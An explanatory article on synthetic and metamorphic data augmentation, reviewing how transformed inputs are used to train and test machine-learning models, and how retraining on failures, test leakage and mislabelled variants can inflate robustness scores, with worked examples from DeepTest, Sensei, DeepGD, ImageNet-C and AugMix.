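# Synthetic and metamorphic data augmentation: when added data improves robustness and when it adds nothing

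## Training data, test data and transformed inputs

Data augmentation means adding transformed or generated examples to a machine-learning model's training set. A developer with 10,000 labelled photographs might add a rotated and a blurred copy of each one, or several thousand pictures from an image generator. The usual aim is to improve robustness, which is how well a model keeps giving correct answers when its inputs change in specified ways. Developers also use the same kinds of altered input to test finished models. Both uses require little new data collection, since one real example can yield hundreds of altered ones. Both can also mislead, partly because of how developers divide their data into training and test sets.

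### Why some data must stay out of development

Training adjusts a model's parameters until the model makes few errors on the training set. Developers then compare several versions of the model on another portion of the data, the validation set, and keep the version that does best. They hold back a further portion, the test set, to estimate how well that version will do on new inputs. If the held-back examples are real and come from the same distribution as the training data, they form an ordinary test set. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes splitting the data this way as the one simple trick that machine learning depends on.

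Test data needs to be separate from development data because a model's score on data used to develop it tends to overstate its accuracy on new data. In the extreme case, a lookup table that stores every training image with its label scores 100% on the training set but cannot classify any other image.

Choosing between models has a milder version of the same effect. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a classifier, each of which would classify 80% of new images correctly. On a validation set of 1,000 images, chance moves each score by about 1.3 percentage points (the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1000)). If the versions err independently, the best of the 20 will typically score a little over 82%. The developer picks that version, although it is no better than the rest. Real versions of a model tend to make overlapping errors, which makes the overestimate smaller but doesn't remove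 it.

Test sets become less reliable in the same way when people reuse them. The direction of the resulting bias is predictable, but its size depends on the case. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) gives the example of machine-learning competitions, where teams submit a model, see its score on a fixed held-out set, and adjust their next submission accordingly. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared public rankings with final rankings, which came from data used only once, in over one hundred Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

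Development data includes everything a developer uses to train a model, tune it or choose its augmentations, not just the training set. A verification set is used only for the final measurement, though in practice the degree of separation from development varies. It is easily confused with the validation set, which is development data. Leakage occurs when information from test data enters development, which raises scores without improving the model. This can happen without bad intent, for example when a developer tries six kinds of blur and keeps the one with the best test score.

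### Transformed inputs and metamorphic relations

A transformed input is the result of applying a rule to a real example, called the source input. The rule might be to rotate an image, add noise or change a name. Synthetic data is a broader term for examples that come from a rule, a simulator or a generative model instead of from the world. A generator is a model that learns from existing examples and then produces new ones.

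To use a transformed input, a developer has to know how the transformation affects the correct answer. A metamorphic relation is a rule stating how the correct output should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a given way. For example, sin(π − x) = sin x for every x. If a programmer writes a sine routine that cuts the usual series short and computes x − x³/6, it returns 0.921 for x = 1.234, and few people could say offhand whether that is right. For π − 1.234 it returns 0.751. The two outputs should be equal, so the programmer can tell that the routine is faulty without looking up the true value, 0.944.

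The outputs need not be equal. Another relation, sin(−x) = −sin x, requires the output to change sign. The faulty routine satisfies this relation at every x, because x − x³/6 also changes sign with x.

Some image transformations preserve the correct label, and others change it. A photograph of a dog rotated by ten degrees should still be labelled "dog", so the rotation is label-preserving. Mirroring a picture of the road ahead, left to right, changes the sign of the correct steering angle, so 12 degrees left becomes 12 degrees right. A developer who mirrored the pictures but kept the old angles would be training a car to steer the wrong way at bends.

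Whether a relation holds depends on the task. Rotating a handwritten 6 by 180 degrees turns it into a 9. The road example also needs some care, because mirroring the scene puts oncoming traffic on the wrong side. Reversing the sign of the steering angle is safe only where the shape of the road determines the steering.

The idea comes from software engineering, where Tsong Yueh Chen developed it in the 1990s. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) objected to setting a test case aside once a program had passed it. One of their examples is a routine that searches the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40 by repeatedly halving it. The routine correctly returns position 6 for the number 25, but it has a bug that makes it skip one element too many whenever it moves to the upper half. Searching for 18 and 40, the neighbours of 25, exposes the bug because the routine finds neither.

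They also wanted a method for programs whose correct output is hard to check, a difficulty testers call the oracle problem. For example, directly checking the answer of a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a large network could mean comparing an enormous number of routes. But if the network has no one-way links, the shortest route from b to a must be as long as the one from a to b, which is easy to test by running the program twice.

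Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2018), in a review also called *Metamorphic Testing*, report that testers used the method to find three faults in the Siemens programs, a suite of small programs that researchers had studied for two decades. A technique of the same kind found over 100 faults in two popular C compilers by using a simple relation. If you delete the statements that a program never executes on a given input, the compiled program should behave exactly as before on that input.

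### Testing without labels

A metamorphic test needs no human label because it compares two outputs of the same model. For example, the tester runs the model on an unlabelled photograph, rotates the photograph, runs the model again and checks whether the answer changed. The pass rate is the share of tests in which the outputs satisfy the expected relation.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2020) brought this to language models with a method called CheckList. Its invariance tests make label-preserving edits, such as swapping one place name for another in a review, and check that the prediction stays the same. Its directional tests check that the prediction moves in a certain way after an edit. Both run on unlabelled text. CheckList also includes minimum functionality tests, which are sets of simple labelled examples.

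This can greatly reduce the work involved. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) describes about 560,000 tests, built from 36 relations, on three large language models that were already old by then (GPT-4, LLaMA 3 and Hermes 2). On average, 18% of the tests failed. People still have to judge correctly whether a relation holds, and a paraphrase can unintentionally change a sentence's meaning. When Terragni's group checked 937 violations by hand, only about 62% were real faults. If that share held throughout, the true failure rate would be nearer 11%.

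A genuine violation of a consistency check shows that at least one of a model's outputs is wrong, but not which one. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) give the example of a forecaster who puts Argentina's chance of winning the World Cup at 50%. Argentina's chance of surviving the group stage must then be at least 50%, so if the forecaster gives a lower figure, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong. They applied the same logic to Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far above human level. They rotated and mirrored 200,000 positions without pawns, which should not change the engine's evaluation. In 0.6% of the positions, the evaluation changed by more than 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1.

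### Why passing is not the same as being right

A classifier that answers "cat" to every picture passes every invariance test, because rotating, blurring or darkening a picture never changes its answer. The classifier is still useless, and a training procedure that rewarded only invariance could produce it.

Directional tests catch a model whose answer stays the same when it should change, but they miss some faulty models. For example, the mirrored-road test requires the steering angle to change sign when the image is flipped. A model that always outputs zero degrees passes because minus zero is zero.

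A correct program must satisfy any metamorphic relation that applies to it, but an incorrect program may satisfy it too, as the 2018 review by Chen and colleagues points out. For example, Fluri and colleagues asked the language model GPT-3.5-turbo for bail decisions, then made the defendant's criminal record *worse*. The model switched from refusing bail to granting it in only 78 of 1,560 cases. They suspect that the rate was low because each case consisted of a few simple features, which makes a consistent rule easy to apply. A model can also apply a bad rule consistently, so the low rate doesn't show that the bail decisions were good.

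One remedy is to use labels again. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied language models that judge which of two answers is better. They showed each pair in both orders and counted a judge as robust on that pair only if it picked the better answer both times. A judge that always picks the longer answer would be consistent under every swap, but would get no credit for the pairs where the longer answer is worse. This method requires the tester to know which answer is better.

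Pass rates still have some value. The 2018 review cites an experiment on six programs in which three to six varied relations, on average, were enough to reveal at least 90% of the faults that a full check of the outputs could detect. For image classifiers, *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization* (2022) found a reasonably good correlation between accuracy and a measure of invariance that also takes the model's confidence into account, both on the standard ImageNet photographs and on three image sets from other distributions. Plain agreement between predictions correlated less well on those other sets. Classifiers trained in the ordinary way, to get labels right, do not end up answering "cat" for every image. The correlation gives much less assurance about a model trained to raise its pass rate.

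A claim of robustness also has to specify which changes it covers. If a classifier's training set included copies with Gaussian blur, which smoothly softens the whole picture, its score on new photographs with the same blur measures robustness to a known change. Motion blur belongs to the same transformation family, meaning a group of transformations with similar effects on the input. If the developer kept motion blur out of training, a good score on it is evidence of robustness to unseen changes within that family. A score on artificial blur does not measure robustness to naturally occurring changes, which is usually what users care about. For example, a photograph taken through a scratched phone lens on a wet evening may combine blur, glare and poor light.

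### Where an added example gets its information

Generated examples can add information about the world to a training set only if the generator draws on something besides that set. Let W stand for the facts about the world that a model should learn, S for the training set, and G for examples from a generator that learned from S alone and has no other knowledge of W built into its design. G then depends on W only through S, so I(W; S, G) = I(W; S), where I is the mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. This equality holds however many examples the generator produces.

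Knowledge can enter the training data through a designer who knows that a certain change leaves the correct answer the same. Chen, Poon and colleagues (2021) make this argument in *Use of Metamorphic Relations as Knowledge Carriers to Train Deep Neural Networks*, using a photograph of a lion. Training on the photograph and its mirror image, both labelled "lion", gives the network the information that mirroring an animal's image does not change its species. For handwritten digits, Chen and colleagues mirrored only 0, 1 and 8, because these remain the same digits when mirrored.

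In a small experiment, Chen and colleagues also trained one network on real digits and another on a set of the same size in which transformed copies replaced some of the real digits. For each of five relations, they report a setting in which the second network did significantly better on new digits, so a transformed copy could help more than another real example. The evidence is thin because the experiment is preliminary, as they say themselves, the training-set sizes and proportions of copies differ between relations, and they give p-values without the size of the gains.

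A generator trained on outside data can also add information that the developer's own data lacks. For example, the hundreds of millions of web pictures used to train an image generator may well include snow-covered stop signs, even if the developer's own 10,000 photographs include none. The generated images can reproduce some of that information, including its errors.

The simplest way to add data is to collect new real observations, for example by photographing and labeling more stop signs. This is usually the most expensive option, but new observations can show that the designer's assumption was false or that the generator's pictures were wrong.

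An added copy with none of this behind it can still help, as a regulariser. A regulariser is anything in training that discourages a model from fitting the accidental details of its training set. The effect is easy to see in a linear model that predicts y as w·x. Replace each input x by copies x + ε, where ε is random noise with mean zero and variance σ² in every coordinate. The expected squared error becomes

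E[(y − w·(x + ε))²] = (y − w·x)² + σ²‖w‖².

The extra term penalises large weights, whether or not such noise occurs in real use. This is consistent with the argument about information, because no real learning algorithm extracts everything its training set contains, and such a penalty may help it make better use of what is there. The developer could instead write the penalty into the training objective and skip the copies. Adding one exact copy of every example has no such effect, because the average error stays the same for every w, so the best-fitting model does not change.

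### Teaching a behaviour and sampling it

The same rotated photograph can be used to train a model or to test it. During training, the learning algorithm changes the parameters until the model tends to give the answer that the developer supplied. A test samples how the model already behaves. If a model passes 450 of 500 tests drawn at random from a large pool, a tester can estimate its pass rate on the whole pool at 90%, give or take about 2.6 points.

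That estimate depends on the 500 inputs having played no part in development. If developers train the model on them, its score on them may rise to 100%, as the lookup table's would, regardless of how it performs on the rest of the pool. The model may have improved on the rest too, but its score on the 500 inputs can no longer measure that. Developers who retrain a model on the tests it failed therefore need fresh inputs to measure any improvement.

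A rotated copy of a training photograph does not count as a fresh input. It shares almost everything with the original, so a model that has memorised the original may get the copy right for that reason alone. A new photograph rotated by an angle used in training is a fair test of unseen inputs, but only under a rotation the model was trained on.

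## Retraining models on the test inputs they failed

When a programmer fixes a bug, the program normally handles the failed test case correctly from then on. A neural network has no faulty line to correct, so developers add the failed inputs to the training set and retrain the model, hoping that it also improves on similar inputs. Software-engineering researchers do this in a loop. They transform source inputs, run the model, collect the inputs whose outputs violate a metamorphic relation, retrain on them and test again. A higher pass rate at the end could mean that the model has improved in general, or only on inputs much like those in the loop. It also doesn't show whether retraining on the failures helped more than retraining on a random sample of transformed inputs would have.

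### Steering in fog and rain

An early example, *DeepTest* (Tian, Pei and colleagues, 2018), tested three neural networks that had placed second, third and sixth in a self-driving competition run by Udacity, an online school. Each network takes camera pictures of the road and outputs a steering angle. Tian and colleagues blurred, shifted, rotated, scaled and sheared the pictures, changed their brightness and contrast, and used Photoshop filters to add fog and rain. Such small changes should leave the correct angle roughly the same.

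Requiring exactly the same angle would have caused many false alarms, because a car can drive safely at slightly different angles. Their relation therefore allows some error:

(θ̂ − θₜ)² ≤ λ · MSE

Here θ̂ is the human label for the original picture, θₜ is the angle the network predicts for the transformed picture, MSE is the network's mean squared error on the original pictures, and λ sets the tolerance. At λ = 5, an angle violates the relation if its error is more than √5, or about 2.2, times the network's root-mean-square error on the originals. The relation is therefore an accuracy test on a transformed picture that keeps its source's label, not a label-free consistency check.

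At a tolerance of λ = 5, Tian and colleagues counted 6,339 violations across the three networks, of which 4,112 came from a single network, Rambo, in fog. The count depends heavily on the tolerance. For simple transformations such as blur and rotation, it fell from 23,391 at λ = 1 to 330 at λ = 5 and 3 at λ = 10.

For the simple transformations, they first dropped any setting that changed a network's average error by more than 0.03. A 30-degree rotation, for example, may change the correct angle, so the old label would be wrong. The filter removes such cases, but it would also remove a harmless transformation that the network handles badly on most pictures.

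They then retrained one network, Epoch. They made foggy and rainy versions of pictures from a recorded drive, added a random 66% of these to the original training data, and tested the network on the other 34% and on the clear originals of those pictures.

| Test pictures | Mean squared error before | Mean squared error after | Fall in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainy versions | 0.13 | 0.07 | 46% |
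| Foggy versions | 0.18 | 0.10 | 44% |
| Clear originals | 0.10 | 0.09 | 10% |

DeepTest added a random sample of fog and rain pictures to the training set, whether or not the network had failed on them. The result supports adding such pictures, but it doesn't show whether failures are especially useful, even though people often cite the paper as evidence for retraining on failures.

The test pictures also closely resembled the ones added to the training set. The same filters produced both, and neighbouring frames of a drive can look almost identical, so a random split probably put near-copies in both sets. The network may even have trained on the foggy version of a frame and been tested on the rainy version. It could have improved partly by becoming familiar with that stretch of road. The small gain on clear pictures suggests that familiarity was not the main cause, but only a test on a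 different drive could confirm this.

### Searching for the hardest variant

In 2020, Gao, Saha and colleagues, in *Fuzz Testing based Data Augmentation to Improve Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, moved the search for failures into training itself. Their tool, Sensei, approximates a solution to this problem:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

L is the loss, a number that rises as the model's answer gets worse. For each training image x with label y, the inner step searches for the allowed change δ that gives the highest loss. The outer step adjusts the model's parameters θ to reduce the loss on these changed images.

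Checking every combination of rotation, shift and shear would take too long, so Sensei uses a genetic search. It keeps a small population of combinations for each image, such as "rotate by 4 degrees and shift by 2 pixels". In each epoch (one pass through the training data), it makes new combinations by changing one setting at random or joining parts of two existing ones. It applies them to the original image, runs the model on the results and trains on the variant with the highest loss in place of the original, so the training set stays the same size. It keeps the combinations with the highest loss for the next epoch, so the search adapts as the model changes.

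Gao and colleagues measured robust accuracy, which counts a test image as correct only if the model classifies every tested variant of it correctly. Across 15 models tested with rotation, shift and shear, ordinary training gave an average accuracy of 91.6% on unchanged images but a robust accuracy of only 4.8%. Random augmentation, which trains on one random variant of each image per epoch, raised robust accuracy to 65.8%, and Sensei raised it to 79.9%. The gap was larger with six kinds of transformation and 13 models, where robust accuracy was 43.8% with random augmentation and 66.0% with Sensei.

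A simpler method, which makes ten random variants of each image and trains on the worst one, achieved most of that advantage without a genetic search. It reached 75.3% with three transformations and 59.4% with six, about 70% of the way from random augmentation to Sensei. Both this method and Sensei use more computing than random augmentation because they run the model on ten candidates before choosing one. The test images were new, but their transformations came from the same ranges as in training, so all these figures measure robustness to known changes.

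Gao and colleagues also tried ordinary retraining on failures. They trained each model on the original images, generated as many variants as Sensei would have examined, added the worst variant of each image, and then trained for five more epochs. The table gives average robust accuracy with three transformations. The random augmentation column averages Gao and colleagues' results for individual models.

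| Data set | Random augmentation | Retraining on worst variants | Sensei |
|---|---|---|---|
| German traffic signs | 73.3% | 78.3% | 88.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 63.0% | 68.2% | 79.7% |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 57.4% | 43.7% | 70.7% |
| IMDB (faces) | 71.6% | 70.2% | 81.8% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 65.6% | 68.3% | 80.2% |

Retraining on failures did better than random augmentation on three data sets and worse on two, including CIFAR-10, where it trailed by nearly 14 points. Gao and colleagues point out that the set of failures doesn't change during retraining, whereas Sensei searches for new ones in every epoch. An image that was hard for the original model may be easy for the model two epochs later. The training schedule may also matter, since the retrained models were trained on transformed images for only five epochs.

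### Choosing which failures to use

A generator can produce far more failures than a developer can afford to label or train on. In 2021, Wang, Chen and colleagues, in *RobOT*, proposed choosing them by their value for retraining. They worked with adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes computed to make the model err. Their measure, first-order loss, is

c(x) = ε · ‖g(x)‖

where ε is the largest allowed change and g(x) is the gradient at the input x, which tells how fast the loss changes as the pixels change. If c(x) is near zero, small further changes would not raise the loss much, so the search has roughly reached a local worst case. One of their selection rules takes half of the tests from the bottom of the ranking and half from the top, to mix strong and weak examples. Another samples evenly across the whole range.

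RobOT compared its rules for selecting tests with DeepGini, which prefers inputs on which the model is unsure between several classes. After retraining on equal numbers of tests, RobOT's rules improved robustness by 30% to 85% more than DeepGini did, depending on which tool had generated the tests. RobOT also compared its test generator with ADAPT, which looks for inputs that activate new parts of the network. RobOT's generator improved robustness by 39.7 points on average, against 24.8 for ADAPT, with about a quarter fewer inputs. Neither comparison measures RobOT's gain over random augmentation.

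In *DeepGD*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024) start from a different concern, that retraining on a hundred failures with the same cause may help little more than retraining on one. DeepGD searches a pool of unlabelled images for a varied set that the model is uncertain about. It measures uncertainty with the Gini score, 1 − Σpᵢ², where pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to class i. The score is 0 when the model is certain and 0.5 when it is evenly split between two classes. To get variety, DeepGD represents each image as a vector of numbers describing its visual features and favours sets whose vectors point in very different directions.

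Aghababaeyan and colleagues estimated the number of distinct faults by grouping similar errors. With 100 tests, DeepGD found between 39% and 59% of the faults that a set of that size could have found, compared with 10% to 14% for random selection. Tian and colleagues had guided part of their 2018 search by neuron coverage, which counts how many of a network's units a test activates. In this comparison, selecting tests by neuron coverage found only 4% to 25% of the faults, little better than random selection.

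Aghababaeyan and colleagues used DeepGD to select 300 images from the test set, which they added to the training set for retraining. They measured the result on the original test set and on a new one, which they made by shearing, rotating, zooming, blurring and changing the brightness of every original test image. They considered the new set fairer because none of its images had been used in retraining.

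That is true of the exact images, but not of their source images. Each of the 300 selected images has five transformed copies in the new set. For a dataset with 10,000 original test images, that is 1,500 of the 50,000 copies, or 3%. For SVHN, which has 26,032 test images, it is about 1.2%. If a model misclassified all of those copies before retraining and classified them all correctly afterwards, the overlap alone would raise its score by 3 percentage points, or about 1.2 on SVHN.

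This overlap is too small to explain most of the improvement. On the new set, DeepGD gained between 6.2 and 15.8 points in five of the six combinations of model and data set, and 1.3 points in the sixth, which used SVHN. The overlap matters more for the comparison between selection methods, because DeepGD's lead over the next best method was between 0.07 and 2.7 points. Each method had its own 300 images, but a method that picked more failures had more to gain from having copies of them in the test. Removing all the selected sources and their copies before scoring would solve the problem, and is a form of splitting by source input.

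The starting models also make the gains harder to interpret, because Aghababaeyan and colleagues deliberately undertrained some of them to leave room for improvement. Their LeNet-5 network classified 87.9% of handwritten digits correctly before retraining, whereas Wang and colleagues' LeNet-5 started at 99.0%. The weaker network's accuracy on the original test set rose by 9.3 points after retraining with 300 images added to 60,000, but some of this gain may have come from the additional training rather than the added images. Retraining with 300 random images, or with none, would show how much.

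### Scoring with the relations used for retraining

The measurement is even weaker if the same relations are used for both retraining and scoring. *Enhancing Deep Learning Model Robustness through Metamorphic Re-Training* (Mostafa, Lotfy and Togru, 2024), a student project at the Technical University of Munich, uses them for both. In each cycle, the software tests an image classifier, finds the relations it violated and uses the corresponding transformations to augment the next round of training data. The software trains the classifier with semi-supervised algorithms, which learn from a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. The robustness score is the pass rate on tests from the same pool of relations.

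The table gives averages over four training algorithms. Top-5 accuracy counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the model's five best guesses.

| Data set and method | Top-5 accuracy | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard augmentation | 67.5% | 75.75% |
| CIFAR-10, retraining on failed relations | 63.25% | 84.75% |
| CIFAR-100, standard augmentation | 12% | 72.5% |
| CIFAR-100, retraining on failed relations | 11% | 72.5% |

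On CIFAR-10, robustness rose by 9 points while accuracy fell by about 4. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so random guessing gives a top-5 accuracy of 50%, and neither method did much better than that. On CIFAR-100, average robustness did not change, although results for individual algorithms ranged from a fall of 22 points to a rise of 32. Mostafa and colleagues report an average gain of 17 percent in their summary, which doesn't match either pair of averages.

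One model without metamorphic retraining passed all its tests on CIFAR-100, but its top-5 accuracy was 6%, where chance is 5%, so it was hardly more useful than a classifier that gives every image the same answer. Retraining lowered its pass rate to 80% and left its accuracy at 6%. Mostafa and colleagues also report accuracy because they recognise that their robustness score can mislead in this way. In another experiment, with plenty of labelled images, every model passed all its tests with or without metamorphic retraining. The pass rate therefore could not distinguish between the methods, although their top-5 accuracies varied between 22% and 28%.

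The data set is also extremely small. Mostafa and colleagues say they used 0.1% of the original data, split into 10% labelled, 70% unlabelled and 20% test images. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have 60,000 images each, so this would leave 6 labelled images, 42 unlabelled and 12 for testing. Six labelled images can't cover ten classes, let alone a hundred. With 12 test images, each image changes accuracy by 8.3 points, and the standard error of an accuracy near 65% is about 14 points. The average fall in accuracy on CIFAR-10 amounts to half a test image. Some scores, such as 55%, are impossible for a single count out of 12, so Mostafa and colleagues may have averaged several measurements or used more images than they state.

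Mostafa and colleagues tested the value of failures more directly with a second version of the loop, which used all the relations, whether or not the model had violated them. Its average robustness on CIFAR-10 was 75.75%, the same as with standard augmentation, while the version that focused on failures reached 84.75%. However, they describe this experiment as using 1% of CIFAR-10 as labelled data, yet their scores for the failure-focused version are identical to those from the experiment with 0.1%. It is unclear whether the two versions trained on the same number of images, so the difference in robustness may not be due to the focus on failures.

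### When the expected answer is wrong

A model can also fail a test because the test's label is wrong. Mzoughi, Haj yahmed and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* that generators often change an input slightly and assume that its label still applies. They compared four generators, two that alter existing images and two that use generative models, on how many errors each exposes, how natural and varied its inputs are, and how efficiently it produces them. None of these criteria measures how often labels are wrong, since an image can look natural and still show a different digit from the one on its label.

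Tian and colleagues checked their 6,339 violations by hand and judged 130 of them, about 2%, to be false alarms. The rate was 8% for simple transformations and under 1% for fog. They describe this check as subjective and approximate. False alarms can be much more common in other settings. In Terragni's hand-checked sample from language models, about 38% of the violations were false alarms.

Selecting only the failed inputs increases the proportion with wrong labels. Suppose a developer makes 1,000 transformed images, and the transformation has changed the correct label of 20 of them. The model misclassifies 5% of the other 980, which gives 49 real failures. If it gives the correct new answer for all 20 mislabelled images, the test counts those as failures too. Wrong labels then make up 2% of the whole set but 29% of the failures. This proportion grows as the model improves. If the model misclassified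 only 1% of the valid images, about two-thirds of the failures would have wrong labels.

Retraining on these images would push the model towards the wrong answer, and if the next test uses the same faulty rule, the pass rate may rise. In an experiment in the Munich report, for example, Mostafa and colleagues rotated handwritten digits by 180 degrees and, as they describe it, changed the label "6" to "9" and "2" to "5". The first change is right, but a 2 turned upside down still looks roughly like a 2. They used the same rule to label the rotated test set, so a model that learned to call an upside-down 2 a "5" would have scored better than one that recognised it correctly.

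Searching for the worst variant carries a similar risk, because an image whose correct label has changed tends to have a high loss. Gao and colleagues reduced this risk by limiting the size of each transformation, such as capping rotations at 30 degrees. They also applied every recipe to the original image so that changes could not build up. A developer who retrains on a few hundred failures can have someone check the labels first.

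### Evidence that would favour failures

The argument for retraining on failures is that it uses labels and training time efficiently. If a model already classifies 95 of 100 rotated images correctly, it probably has more to learn from the other five. Gao and colleagues' results support this when the failures are updated during training. Training on the worst of ten new variants in each epoch gave a robust accuracy 10 to 16 points higher than training on a random one. Their results were mixed when they retrained only once on a fixed set of failures.

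A direct test would compare three copies of one trained model. The developer would retrain one copy on failures with checked labels, another on the same number of random inputs from the same pool of transformed images, and the third for the same amount of further training with no new inputs. The developer would then run the same tests on all three, using new source images, and report both accuracy and pass rate. Selecting failures is worthwhile only if the copy retrained on them outperforms the copy retrained on random inputs by more than the results vary between repeated training runs.

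Testing a retrained model with the same transformations used in retraining measures its robustness only to those transformations. To find out whether the benefit extends further, the developer also has to test the model on metamorphic relations that retraining never used, preferably by withholding whole families of transformations from retraining.

Wang and colleagues retrained models on examples from two attack algorithms and tested them on inputs from three other generators. Average accuracy was 19 to 26 points lower than on new examples from the original attacks, and on CIFAR-10 no retrained model scored above 26%. Harder inputs from the other generators may explain some of the drop. Models retrained on tests selected by Wang and colleagues' method still did better in every case than those retrained on tests selected by DeepGini, so the method's advantage carried over to unfamiliar inputs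 even though much of the measured robustness did not.

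## Training on distorted images that resemble the test distortions

Withholding whole families of transformations gives a fair test only if they differ from the ones used in training. This has been hard to arrange in research on image classifiers. Since 2019, many researchers have measured robustness on one set of artificial distortions, ImageNet-C, and kept those distortions out of training. But some of their gains came from training on images that resembled the test images.

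### ImageNet-C and its rule

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C from the validation pictures of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They applied 15 kinds of distortion to every picture at five severities each, producing 75 versions of it.

| Group | Distortions |
|---|---|
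| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression |

They score a classifier on distortion c by comparing its errors with those of AlexNet, a network from 2012:

CE(c) = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s, c)

Here E(s, c) is the classifier's error rate at severity s. Dividing by AlexNet's errors adjusts for some distortions, such as fog, being harder than others. The average over all 15 distortions is the mean corruption error (mCE). ResNet-50, a widely used image network, misclassified 23.9% of clean pictures and had an mCE of 76.7%.

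Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the 15 test distortions because it would make a model look more robust than it is, and they ask researchers who do it to state this clearly. They allow training with other distortions, such as uniform noise, and with ordinary cropping and mirroring. They also supply four extra distortions for tuning, one for each group: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and altered colour saturation.

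Earlier results suggested that leaving the exact test distortions out of training was enough to prevent an unfair advantage. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained networks on distorted pictures. A network trained and tested on uniform noise, which adds a random amount to each pixel, recognised objects better than people who saw each picture for a fifth of a second. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, performed at chance on uniform noise (6.25% with 16 classes), even though the two kinds of noise look much the same to people.

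### How AugMix works

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, followed the rule carefully. They started with the transformations in AutoAugment, an earlier method that searches for a good combination of them. They then removed contrast, colour, brightness and sharpness changes, along with Cutout, which blanks out a square of the picture, because these might overlap with the test distortions. They also used no noise or blur. AugMix turns the remaining transformations into new training images as follows:

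1. It makes three copies of a picture and applies a random chain of one to three transformations to each. One copy might be rotated by 10 degrees and then shifted left, for example.
2. It blends the three results into one image, using random weights that add up to 1.
3. It blends that image with the original picture, again with a random weight.

A long chain of transformations can degrade a picture until its label is no longer reliable. Blending in the original keeps the result recognisable because the blend usually stays close to the original.

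AugMix makes two such images from each original and trains the network with this loss:

L(p₀, y) + λ · JS(p₀; p₁; p₂)

The network predicts class probabilities p₀ for the original and p₁ and p₂ for the two blends. The first term penalises wrong answers on the original. The second, weighted by λ, is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much the three predictions disagree. It is the mean of KL(p₀‖M), KL(p₁‖M) and KL(p₂‖M), where M is the average of the three predictions and KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

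The second term turns a metamorphic relation into a training objective. Alone, it would reward a network that answered "cat" to every picture, but the first term heavily penalises such a network.

On ImageNet-C, AugMix reduced ResNet-50's mCE from 80.6% to 68.4%, and its error on clean pictures from 23.9% to 22.4%. Hendrycks and colleagues also added AugMix's parts one at a time on CIFAR-10-C, which applies the same 15 distortions to small pictures. A Wide ResNet's error fell from 26.9% with ordinary training to 17.0% with random chains, 13.1% with blending added, and 11.2% with the consistency term added. Most of the gain therefore came from the chains and blending.

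*AugMax* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) combines AugMix with a search for hard examples like Sensei's. It replaces AugMix's random blending weights with ones that raise the model's loss as much as possible. AugMax outperformed earlier methods by 3.03% on CIFAR-10-C but only 0.71% on ImageNet-C. Its advantage over AugMix was small without a new normalisation layer in the network.

### How Patch Gaussian works

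Patch Gaussian combines two older methods, Cutout and adding Gaussian noise to the whole picture. Cutout tends to improve accuracy on clean pictures but not robustness to noise, while adding noise everywhere improves robustness to noise but often lowers clean accuracy. In *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation*, Gontijo Lopes, Yin and colleagues (2019) added noise only within a square patch. For each training picture, the method picks a random centre for the patch and a random noise level σ up to a chosen maximum. It then adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each pixel in the patch and clips values outside the valid range. The method is the same as adding noise everywhere if the patch is very large, and very strong noise destroys the patch's contents, much as Cutout does.

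Gontijo Lopes and colleagues chose the patch size and maximum noise level by testing models on pictures with Gaussian noise. Among settings that reached a minimum accuracy on clean *test* pictures, they kept the one most robust to this noise. Gaussian noise is one of the benchmark's 15 distortions, and shot and impulse noise are also pixel-level noise, so their tuning already involved part of the benchmark, although they argue that their procedure avoids overfitting to it. Hendrycks and colleagues avoided this overlap by comparing AugMix with a version of the patch method that used uniform noise. That version reached an mCE of 74.3%.

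Gontijo Lopes and colleagues checked how much of the gain came from the noise distortions in the test. On a version of ImageNet-C with 12 distortions and no extra JPEG compression, Patch Gaussian reduced ResNet-50's mCE by 12.8% compared with ordinary training. Without the three noise distortions, the reduction was only 3.1%, so errors on those three fell by about 42% on average. The gain depended less on noise distortions on CIFAR-10-C, where the reduction was about 20% with them and 14% without them.

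### A blur that nobody put in the training set

AugMix contains no blur, yet its largest improvement on ImageNet-C, after contrast, was on motion blur. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) offer an explanation in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*. They trained several classifiers on CIFAR-10, overlaying randomly transformed copies of each picture as AugMix does, but using only one basic transformation per classifier. On motion blur, the classifiers trained with geometric transformations, such as shifts, did much better than one trained on clean pictures, while those trained with colour changes did no better.

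Overlaying several copies of a photograph, each shifted slightly sideways, produces an image that looks like it was taken with a moving camera. The geometric classifiers had effectively trained on something close to motion blur, although the code contained no blur operation. Training data can include images that resemble a test distortion even when that distortion is excluded by name.

To measure this resemblance, Mintun and colleagues used a classifier trained with only ordinary augmentation. Its last hidden layer turns any picture x into a list of numbers, f̂(x). They described a transformation t by the average change it makes to that list:

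f(t) = E[ f̂(t(x)) − f̂(x) ]

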